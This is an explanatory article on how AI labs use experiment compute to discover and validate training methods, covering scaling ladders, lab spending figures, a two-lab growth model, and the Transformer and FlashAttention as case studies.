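# Experiment compute and algorithmic discovery in AI labs

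## How a new training method is found and tested

Experiment compute is the computing power that an AI company, or lab, uses to try out ways to build a model, as opposed to training the version it releases, which is called the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final training run at under a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies it examined. Research compute is all the computing power a lab uses to develop models rather than to serve customers.

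Analysts disagree about how much labs gain from these experiments. Some think a lab with more chips will also find better methods, so one advantage adds to the other. Others point to important ideas that came out of small experiments, and to how quickly ideas spread. Following the debate requires knowing a few technical terms and how an idea reaches a released model.

### Measuring compute and progress

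Researchers measure the computation used in a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. For language models, they estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For example, Reflection AI's model Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters to process each token, and its main training phase covered 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), so that phase took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

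Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same amount of computation produce a more capable model. These methods range from model architecture to how a lab filters its training text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the term is probably a misnomer, because better data might account for most of the gains.

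Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain more carefully, as a function f(C) such that the new method with C/f(C) of compute matches the old method with C. This allows the gain to differ between small and large runs.

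Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is how much computation a rival using last year's methods would need to match the model.

### From idea to final run

Beam is a convenient example because Reflection described its procedure in some detail. Each of the model's main layers holds 256 sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends every token to eight of them. To keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, the training procedure keeps adjusting it towards an even spread. The team suspected that adjusting at constant strength does harm once the routing has settled, and proposed letting the adjustments fade to zero by the end of training, an idea it had not yet used any compute to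 test.

The next step is a small trial, mainly to rule out bad ideas using little compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation. The standard trial in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of building the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The Hugging Face team felt safe ruling out any change that hurt a small model, but ran a longer test on changes that helped before trusting them.

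Reflection got little signal from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token). Lourie and colleagues got clean trends from models a hundred times smaller, but only by trying 256 combinations of training settings at each size. They saw no trend with 4 or 16 combinations, so testing one idea on small models can take hundreds of runs.

An ablation is a stricter comparison in which the team removes or changes one component, keeps everything else fixed, and measures the difference. If two things changed at once, the team couldn't tell which one raised the score. In practice, labs call almost any controlled comparison an ablation, including many small trials. Hugging Face counts a change as "derisked" when tests show that it improves the abilities the team cares about, or brings another benefit such as lower memory use, without an unacceptable loss of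 performance. The change then joins the baseline that the next candidate has to beat. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and Lyu, 2025) says that data teams at the leading companies do much the same with small "proxy" models, and that researchers have a limited understanding of when the results carry over to full-size training.

A scaling study repeats the comparison at several model sizes. Reflection calls its version a ladder, and uses sizes from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters to test changes for a target model with 23 billion active parameters. The team first trains the baseline at every size and fits the curve L = aCᵇ + c to the results, where C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Because b is negative, loss falls towards a floor at c as compute rises. The team then trains the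 changed model and uses the curve to find how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that by the compute the changed model used gives the compute-equivalent gain. If the changed model used 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss that the baseline reaches at 1.2 × 10²¹, the gain is 1.2.

Reflection treats any difference within 5% as noise. It adopts a change only if the gain holds from one rung to the next and the change doesn't make training unstable or hurt test scores. Every change to the recipe, including the router adjustment, had to meet these criteria.

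A ladder can take little compute. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), training the full ladder of small models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. By the rule of six, that is about 1% of the compute used to train the two large models whose performance the researchers wanted to predict. But a lab comparing many recipes has to train a new ladder for each one.

Labs then make large trial runs to reduce risk. Changes that each help alone may interfere with one another, so Reflection occasionally bundled many of them and trained a model at the next-largest size. If the result met the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. OpenAI did something similar before GPT-4.5, its largest model of early 2025. "We had a number of very large de-risking runs," a member of the team said in a discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations. Such runs also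 test the software and hardware. OpenAI's chief system architect said that the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware set-up as GPT-4, because the job no longer fitted in one cluster of chips.

Large trials are a poor way to find out which change caused an improvement. *No Second Run* (2026), from a team at SII and Xinxu AI, describes two pilots for a 30-billion-parameter model, one stopped at 1 trillion tokens and the other at 3 trillion, before a main run of 11.8 trillion. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score over 22 tests was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The team changed the data and the training recipe together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which change caused this large improvement.

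The last step is to use the method in the final training run. Beam's took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, and the finished model's results matched the prediction from the ladder. Hugging Face, by contrast, had to restart SmolLM3's main run after 1 trillion tokens, despite having run more than 100 ablations. The SII and Xinxu team is sceptical of ladders for complicated questions, because using one means assuming that only size changes. They used their pilots to find faults and did not try to extrapolate scores.

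### Why labs do not test ideas at full size

Testing each idea at the scale of the final run would avoid these problems, but a fair test would take two such runs, one with the change and one without. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money by dividing by the number of FLOP a chip actually delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. Using their figure for the H800, an Nvidia chip, and assuming that it runs at 25% of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour, each run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million.

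Time is as much of an obstacle as money, because a full run can occupy most of the capacity of its chips for months. A 2025 Transformer article, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reported that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI, whose estimates the figure was based on, called the prospect "pretty irresponsible". In the same article, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas argued for experimenting first: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

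And most ideas fail, so a lab that tested them at full size would spend most of its money on failures.

### An invented budget

The figures in this example are invented. A lab plans a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP and sets aside the same amount for experiments. It runs 1,000 trials at 10²² FLOP each, then tests the methods that pass in 200 runs at 10²³, 40 at 10²⁴ and 3 at 10²⁵, dropping some methods at each stage. The four stages use 1, 2, 4 and 3 times 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 10²⁶, which is enough for only one run at full size.

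A second lab has a tenth as much compute for experiments, 10²⁵ FLOP. It can run fewer tests at the same sizes, or the same number of smaller tests.

| FLOP per run | Larger lab | Smaller lab, fewer tests | Smaller lab, smaller tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10²² | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 10²³ | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

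If the smaller lab runs fewer tests, it screens a tenth as many ideas. It still can't test at the largest size, because one run at 10²⁵ FLOP would use its whole budget, so in the example it does extra runs at 10²⁴ instead. If it runs smaller tests, it can screen as many ideas as its rival, but it never sees whether any of them work above 10²⁴ FLOP. How much that matters depends on the size of the lab's final training run. If that run is also a tenth the size of its rival's, the lab's largest test is still a tenth of the target, as at the larger lab. If the lab wants to train a model as big as its rival's, it has to extrapolate a hundredfold, while the rival extrapolates tenfold.

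### Finding an idea and validating it

As a third option, the smaller lab could match the larger lab's first stage of 1,000 trials at 10²² FLOP each, but this would use its entire budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. That stage accounts for 80% of the larger lab's runs and 10% of its computation, while the 43 runs at the two largest sizes use 70% of the computation.

Discovering a method takes much less compute than validating it. To discover a method, someone has to think of it and see a promising result, perhaps on eight GPUs over a weekend. Validating it means gathering enough evidence, at sizes close enough to the target, to justify using it in a final run. Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team at Anthropic called Science of Scaling, described validation to Air Street Press in *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026). He said useful results go to the people deciding on the big runs, who want less uncertainty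 before they commit the compute.

Methods that improved a model in their original papers can fail to do so when retested. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It compared 20 designs, including the unmodified baseline, under identical training conditions. Almost all the changes came with a claimed gain, and each had at least one published evaluation on a model of 0.5 billion parameters or more. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two then failed to train stably at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method, so the shared settings may have caused some of the failures.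 Even so, a lab that had adopted all the changes because of the original papers would have made its model worse.

Much of the later disagreement is about whether finding ideas or testing them holds labs back. If good ideas are scarce, a clever team with few chips can compete, and a tenfold budget mostly adds more trials of mediocre ideas. If plausible ideas are plentiful and it is hard to know which of them work in a very large model, a lab with enough compute for runs at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP can learn things that its rivals can get only by copying. Better methods also raise the effective compute of everything the lab trains afterwards, including its experiments. The disagreement is therefore also about whether a lab that can run more and larger experiments finds better methods, and whether its lead grows.

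## The case that a compute lead becomes an algorithmic lead

The argument that a lab with more chips will also find better methods has four steps:

1. A lab can't know whether a new method works until it has tested it.
2. Tests use compute, and the tests that come closest to a final training run use the most.
3. A lab with more research compute can therefore test more methods and run larger tests.
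4. So it finds good methods sooner, adopts fewer bad ones, and improves faster than a rival with fewer chips.

Few people would dispute that labs have to test their ideas, since many published changes to the Transformer failed when Zhao and colleagues retested them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes researchers and compute as useful only in combination. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there would be nothing worth running on the chips.

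There is also some evidence that testing ideas takes increasing amounts of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 methods used in pretraining two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Barnett estimated how many FLOP the developers of each method used, and found that the figure doubled each year among methods that took significant resources. But developers may have used more compute than they needed. The same doubling would appear if ideas had become harder to test, or if compute had become plentiful and researchers had stopped using it sparingly.

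The last step of the argument is the weakest. A lab tests its most promising ideas first, so with ten times the compute it would use part of the increase to test ideas that looked less promising. Extra compute probably helps, but the premises don't show whether it makes a lab three times as fast or only 5% faster.

### Anson Ho's version

Anson Ho makes a version of this argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). He concludes that labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by using it more efficiently. He thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster, because testing whether a method scales takes a lot of compute.

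Ho also argues that some methods, including the Transformer, save proportionally more computation in larger runs, so the same discovery is worth more to the lab with more chips. Ho adds that the leading labs can pay for better staff. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. Rich labs can therefore hire the talented researchers a small lab would need to make up for its shortage of chips.

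Ho's historical evidence is that OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). This is suggestive at best. Ho concedes in a footnote that these ideas may not have needed much compute. Companies with many chips also tend to have many good researchers, so it is hard to know which mattered.

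He grants the smaller labs one advantage, since they lose less when a radical design fails. A failed run ten times the size wastes ten times the compute, so the leaders may stick to designs they trust, while a lab short of chips has a strong reason to look for large savings in compute.

Some of the progress usually attributed to ideas may also be due to compute. Common estimates of algorithmic progress attribute the whole saving in computation to newer methods, but researchers found many of these methods by trial and error, on chips that made each trial cheap. With the chips of 2011, they might never have run the trials, or might have run them at sizes too small to convince anyone. If so, these estimates understate how much progress depended on hardware. But this argument applies to the field as a whole. Chips got cheaper for everyone, including university groups, and it doesn't follow that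 one lab gains as much from having ten times as many chips as its rival.

### A widening gap and a feedback loop

People who say a compute lead compounds may mean that the gap in methods widens steadily, or that the lead makes the leader faster and faster. The second claim needs much more evidence.

An efficiency gap between two labs can widen without any feedback. If one lab makes its methods 3 times as efficient every year and another makes its methods 1.5 times as efficient, the ratio between their efficiencies doubles annually, even though neither lab's rate of improvement is rising. A constant difference in research compute would be enough to cause this.

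With feedback, a lab's research success speeds up its later research. Better methods could do this by reducing the computation the lab needs to train a test model of a given quality. A better model could also attract more customers, whose payments would let the lab buy more chips and use some of them for experiments.

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for some experiments, but not all. If a lab wants to test whether a new way of filtering data helps a model that can already write working programs, better methods let it train such a model with less compute. But testing whether training stays stable in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires a run of roughly that size, however good the lab's methods are. And a lab that uses better methods to build a stronger model, rather than to save money, will want stronger test models as well.

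The same loop is central to the debate over whether AI systems that find better algorithms for building AI could set off a "software intelligence explosion". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two things that might prevent it. New algorithms may get harder to find, and software improvements may depend heavily on physical resources such as compute, which are harder to scale up. Both would also weaken the loop in a lab staffed entirely by people.

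Ho claims only that a tenfold gap is hard to offset, not that it must grow. He guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs has not changed much, and that this is why their gap in capabilities has held fairly steady. His account fits a stable lead better than a compounding one, because if a constant compute gap always produced a widening gap in methods, the gap in capabilities should have grown. However, he expects the compute gap to widen in the near term because of American data-centre construction and limits on chip exports to China.

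### Two labs with equal staff

A simple model shows roughly how large the effect could be. It has two labs with equally good researchers, one with ten times as much research compute as the other, and assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.45. The exponent comes from a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses. Research labour has an exponent of 0.55 in the same formula.

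Ten to the power of 0.45 is about 2.8, so the richer lab progresses 2.8 times as fast. If it makes its methods 3 times as efficient each year, the poorer lab needs 2.8 years for the same improvement. The poorer lab's methods therefore become 3^(1/2.8), or about 1.48, times as efficient each year.

The richer lab's methods are 3 ÷ 1.48, or about 2 times, as efficient as its rival's after one year, and about 4 times as efficient after two. If the richer lab also uses ten times as much physical computation in its final runs, its lead in effective compute grows from 10 times at the start to 20 times after one year and 41 times after two.

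The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption of a threefold improvement each year. Ho warned in his earlier essay for Epoch AI that estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten if some of the statistical assumptions behind them were relaxed. If the richer lab improved only twofold a year, the gap in methods after one year would be 1.6-fold. If it improved tenfold, the gap would be 4.4-fold.

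The size of the compute gap matters less. If the other lab had half the richer lab's research compute instead of a tenth, it would fall behind by a factor of 1.3 in the first year. Even a lab that made no progress would fall behind by only a factor of 3, which is how much its rival improves in that year.

### What the model leaves out

The exponent already includes one kind of diminishing return, since ten times the compute brings only 2.8 times the progress. But the model assumes a lab can keep up the same pace forever. Improvements may get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ideas, which would slow the leader first because it has used up more of them.

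If each doubling of a lab's efficiency halves the pace at which the same research compute produces further gains, the richer lab's efficiency lead is 1.5-fold after one year and 1.8-fold after two, and it eventually levels off at no more than 2.8-fold.

Feedback has the opposite effect. Suppose ideas don't get harder to find, and every gain in efficiency cuts the compute an experiment needs by the same factor. The gap is then 3-fold after one year, and soon after two years the richer lab's efficiency becomes infinite in the formula. That is impossible, so any model with this much feedback also needs something that slows the lab's progress. If ideas get harder to find and experiments need less compute, both at the rates assumed here, the gap levels off at about 6.6-fold.

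| Assumption | Gap in methods after one year | After two years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | Grows without limit |
| Ideas get harder to find | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | Levels off at 2.8-fold |
| Experiments get cheaper | 3.0-fold | Over 8,000-fold | Infinite soon after two years |
| Both | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | Levels off at 6.6-fold |

The rates in the table are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. If ideas get harder to find faster than experiments get cheaper, a constant advantage in compute eventually produces a constant advantage in methods. If the reverse is true, the lead in methods keeps growing. The exponent of 0.45 alone doesn't determine which case applies.

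The model also leaves out spillovers between the labs (discoveries that spread through papers, staff moves, imitation or rumour). If the lab with less compute can copy every method within a year, it is never more than a year's progress behind, which is a factor of 3. The factor falls to 1.7 with a six-month delay and 1.3 with a three-month delay.

Ho doubts that copying would do much to close a tenfold gap. The leaders can copy too, especially from labs that publish their models, and researchers move in both directions. Even a lab that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival moved further ahead. In the two-lab model, though, three months is worth only that factor of 1.3. Delays of this length would leave the richer lab with only a small algorithmic lead, though that and its original tenfold lead in chips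 may well be enough to keep it in front.

Ho gives more weight to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He guesses that it could reduce a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but not remove it. Distillation makes up for missing compute without giving the smaller lab its rival's methods, so the gap between the two labs' models could end up smaller than the gap between their methods.

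### What labs spend on experiments

How labs divide their research budgets is evidence of what they believe. Denain and Wu estimated what share went to final training runs at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share on final runs | Spent on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
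| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published for their share offerings in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai's figure covers only the fees it paid to outside computing services. The company also owns and leases some equipment, so its true total is higher and the fraction that went to final runs is probably lower.

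Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models each company released in a window one quarter later than the spending period, since companies pay for the computation before a model comes out. To convert FLOP into dollars, they assumed that chips mostly ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to see how much the answer could vary. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, their article gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share.

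The OpenAI total is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, plus $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed this meant two years, which would make the full research cost for 2024 $2 billion. It added the two figures together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. Final runs make up 9.6% of the resulting $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share would be 8%. If the $1 billion was already the full research cost, the share would be 12%, so final runs are a small part of the total in all three cases.

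GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's final-run spending. Epoch estimated that its training used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each, training would cost about $400 million, out of about $480 million for all the released models. For other models, Epoch had to guess the number of FLOP used in training, sometimes very roughly. Its range for Sora Turbo, a video model, is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

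OpenAI therefore spent more than nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final runs. If its managers had seen little value in that work, they could have trained much larger models instead, or saved the money. Part of this spending may have other explanations, such as the need to keep rented chips busy between final runs. But it would be strange for three companies to spend this way if none of them believed that experiments improved their models.

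The other money paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data (training text that models generate), basic research and models that the companies never released. Some of that spending is a production cost, such as generating text for a final run whose recipe the lab has already chosen. Research compute also includes safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

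Spending is also a poor measure of computation. Chips sit idle between experiments and lose time to failed jobs and debugging, while engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If OpenAI's other work used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP, still a minority but more than their 9.6% share of spending.

The budgets are also evidence about copying. A lab that could learn everything from its rivals would skip most experiments and put its money into final runs. Ho points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on other research computing than on final runs, so copying can't have replaced their own experiments. Denain and Wu are more cautious. They say MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits the idea that followers can skip some of the work, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell.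 The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the cost of experiments for Hailuo.

A gap in research compute carries over into spending on experiments, which is the useful finding for the two-lab model. OpenAI spent about 41 times as much as MiniMax outside final runs, and about 24 times as much as Z.ai, over slightly different periods. The smaller companies already spent most of their money on experiments, so they had little room to make up for their smaller budgets by shifting more money there.

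### Whether revenue buys the next experiments

Anthropic's filing for a share offering, dated 26 October 2026, gives more recent figures for a leading lab. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. These figures separate research from serving customers, whereas Denain and Wu separate final runs from other research.

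Research may be taking a growing part of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a 60:40 split. If everything in the 2026 bill that did not go to serving customers went to research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research compute in six months, more than in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2025 estimate is based on press reports of the company's projections.

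The filing also shows whether revenue covers the cost of compute. In *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Michael Parekh calculated that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, as quarterly revenue rose from $376 million to $11.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, so customers were by then roughly covering the current bill.

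Most of the money for Anthropic's future chips is coming from investors, who expect the revenue to come later. The company has committed to about $800 billion of computing contracts, or around twelve years of revenue at the rate it reported to investors for the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, it raised $110.8 billion from financing, 28 times what its operations brought in. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth at the leading labs. Better models do seem to lead to more chips, but this depends on investors' expectations, and Anthropic itself expects its revenue growth to slow.

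It is harder to show that better methods started the loop. Customers pay for a product, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly with its coding tool, Claude Code. Better training methods probably made the underlying model more useful, but so did more compute, and the accounts don't separate the two effects.

The loop has not always favoured the lab with the most compute, either. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, more than Anthropic spent a year later. Yet Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, which is increasing about threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a compute lead reliably led to a larger one, OpenAI should have pulled away. This shows that a lab can start well behind in compute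 and still increase its compute spending faster than the leader. But both companies are compute-rich, so it does not show that a lab with a tenth of their chips could do the same.

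## The case that good ideas do not need the most compute

Some researchers think labs run short of good ideas well before they run short of chips, so ten times as much compute would do little to speed up their research. The experiments behind several important methods ran on one machine. A team that can't buy more chips has to look for ways to use less compute, while a rich lab can put that off.

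If good ideas do not need the most compute, the exponent on compute in the two-lab model is well below 0.45. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the research compute would make a lab 1.26 times as fast, compared with 2.8 times at 0.45.

### More companies than ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made this case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said the rush to build larger models had led everyone to do the same thing, and that there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

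Sutskever thinks research can stall for lack of ideas, or for lack of the compute and engineering needed to carry them out. He said that in the 1990s people had good ideas but had only enough compute for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. Compute has grown so much since then that he doubts a lab needs much more of it to prove an idea.

Whether he is right depends on how many ideas a lab has. The hypothetical labs with experiment budgets of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP can run 1,000 and 100 first trials, respectively. If the researchers at each lab think of 80 ideas worth trying, both labs can test them all, and the larger one has 920 trials left for ideas its researchers did not think worth trying. If they think of 800, the smaller lab leaves 700 untested. Sutskever believes real labs are closer to the first case.

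Sutskever's evidence is historical. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, needed two GPUs. He said no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. That guess may be too high, since by Barnett's hardware figures, 64 of those chips have less peak capacity than a single H100. Sutskever added that even the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1 was arguably not very compute-heavy.

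He also thinks good judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. When a result contradicts an idea, the cause may be a bug, and a researcher with a strong sense of how things should work will keep debugging. This would let a lab learn more from each trial, though a researcher with the same conviction can also spend years on a bad idea.

Sutskever accepts that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when all its rivals follow the same approach. Patel said the Transformer became the standard because people kept confirming that it worked at larger sizes, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with less compute than its rivals, would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer.

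Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. He also said that a lab with a very different method doesn't need the largest possible test to show that the method works. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised.

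This makes SSI a poor example of a lab short of compute. Its $3 billion is about 21 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, although SSI also has to pay its staff and make the money last. Sutskever's argument mainly supports the claim that a well-funded lab can get by with less compute than the leading labs have. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, and SSI had no product at the time to judge his approach by.

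### What scarcity does to a research agenda

A shortage of chips may also change what researchers look for. Barnett expects researchers with little compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to methods that suit smaller systems. People who make this argument often cite DeepSeek's architecture changes and Moonshot's work on Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training.

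But rich labs would save more money by becoming more efficient. A method that cut all research computing by 15% would have saved OpenAI about $750 million in 2024 and MiniMax about $21 million in the year that Denain and Wu examined. If saving money were the only incentive, the richest labs would work hardest on efficiency.

The argument makes more sense as a claim about what labs prioritize. A lab with plenty of chips can train its next model with existing methods and look for ways to use less compute later, while its best engineers work on something else. A lab with few chips may be unable to train its next model at all until it finds a more efficient method, and it may not find one.

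### The Transformer: a small experiment at a rich company

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a system for translation. The best translation models of the time mostly processed a sentence one position after another, which slowed training because each step had to wait for the one before. In the Transformer, each position draws directly on all the others through a mechanism called attention, so a GPU can process a whole sentence at once.

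"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) describes transformer models trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The smaller base model took 12 hours and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and the big model took three and a half days and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On English-to-German translation, the big model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier result was 26.36, from a group of models whose training took more than three times as much computation.

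Barnett estimates that all the training runs in Vaswani and colleagues' paper, including the ablations, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The paper's own figures imply a higher total, since its two big models, one for German and one for French, alone account for 4.6 × 10¹⁹. Those figures are probably too high, because Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by a speed close to the chips' maximum. By either estimate, Beam's main training phase used tens of thousands of times as much compute.

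The experiment was small, but the team was not short of compute. All eight authors did the work at Google. According to the paper's contribution note, one author evaluated "countless model variants" and another also experimented with new ones. The paper reports about 20 configurations, so the published total leaves out an unknown and possibly much larger number of trials.

A university group with one such machine could have run every experiment in the paper. At 12 hours each, it could have tried about 730 base-sized variants a year. A team with eight machines could have tried that many in about six weeks. This is good evidence that a decisive experiment can take little compute, but weaker evidence that a group with few chips would have found the Transformer as soon, because nobody outside Google knows how much searching came first.

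Other researchers later used far more compute to work on the Transformer than its inventors had reported using. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) describes experiments on English-to-Czech translation that took about four years of GPU time, roughly 50 times the GPU time used to train the original big model. According to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), an automated search for better architectures took the equivalent of 274,120 hours on eight P100s, compared with 84 hours for the original big model.

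Small experiments were enough to show that the Transformer was good. A commenter on *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, an article from Epoch AI, described it as a huge improvement even at very small scale. Its advantage also grew with model size, as Ho notes, and discovering this required large runs. But Google had released the Transformer's code, and many of the later results were public, so a small lab could learn from them without paying for the runs.

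### FlashAttention: a small experiment at a university

Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of N tokens produces a table of N × N scores. Standard software writes the table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. That memory is large, but about ten times slower than the small memory on the processor itself, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

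Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided this by splitting the table into blocks that fit in the fast memory. The obstacle was a step called softmax, which turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and which seems to require the whole row at once. Their program keeps two running numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(score − m) over all the scores so far. When a new block arrives with its own values m′ and ℓ′, the program sets M to the larger of m and m′ and updates the sum to

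e^(m − M) ℓ + e^(m′ − M) ℓ′.

After the last block, the weights are the same as if the program had processed the whole row at once. When training needs the table again, the program recalculates each block instead of storing it.

This requires more arithmetic but takes less time. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, the number of operations rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. On eight A100 GPUs, the team trained a small GPT-2 model in 2.7 days. The same training took 4.7 and 9.5 days with two widely used programs, which produced equally good models. The team also trained the language model BERT-large in 17.4 minutes, beating Nvidia's record of 20 minutes.

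All five authors worked at universities. Barnett estimates that their experiments used 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on hardware equivalent to two or three H100s. By the standards of the leading labs, the team had little compute and used little in its experiments. Nvidia designs the chips and held the speed record, so it had a strong incentive to find the method first.

The group did get help from richer organisations. Dao and colleagues started from Nvidia's code and thank its author for explaining it. Their funding included research credits for Google and Microsoft cloud services. They also thank two Google researchers who had published a memory-saving way to compute attention less than six months earlier.

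FlashAttention was also easier to test than most new methods because it produces the same result as standard attention, apart from tiny rounding differences. A lab can compare the outputs, time a few training steps and adopt it, without training a large model to find out whether it harms quality. A new architecture or a new way to filter data produces a different model, and the lab has to find out whether that model is better.

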